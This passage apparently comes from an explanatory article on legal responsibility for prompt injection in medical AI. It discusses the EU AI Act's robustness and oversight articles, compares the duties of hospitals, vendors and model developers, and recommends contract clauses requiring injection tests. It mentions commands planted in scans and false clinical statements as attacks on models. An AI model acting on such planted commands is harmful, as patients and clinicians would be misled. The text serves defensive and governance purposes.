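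The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to resist injection. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. These attempts include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover a command planted in a scan. A referring doctor's honest error falls outside that description, but the Act's separate requirements on accuracy and human oversight may cover the result. Article 14 requires providers to design for oversight by people who are aware that they may rely too much on the system. In late 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties and regulating medical devices mainly through their own legislation, so hospitals can't count on Article 15 to protect them soon.

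| | Hospital | Product vendor | Developer of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR-SIIM practice parameter | Test, monitor and restrict access; bear responsibility for care | Explain intended use; warn of new versions; preferably show what the model read | No separate role |
| US device law, section 524B | No direct duty | Find and fix flaws; list components | No direct duty unless it also makes the device |
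| EU AI Act as adopted | Follow instructions; assign competent oversight; monitor; keep logs | Resist attacks; design for human oversight | Document the model; test the most capable models against attack |

The hospital has most of the responsibility but the least ability to change the model. Under the practice parameter, practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they provide. A vendor can build filters and narrow permissions into its product, but it often buys the model from another company, and only that company can retrain it. The hospital, the vendor and the model company can each reasonably expect one of the others to deal with injection.

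A hospital can use the purchase contract to ask the vendor to name every field and document that reaches the model, and to show injection tests of the finished product that use both commands and false clinical statements. Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli recommends testing in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, to learn how a product breaks as well as whether it works. The contract can also require the vendor to repeat the tests whenever it changes the underlying model, since a new version may resist commands better but accept false statements more readily.
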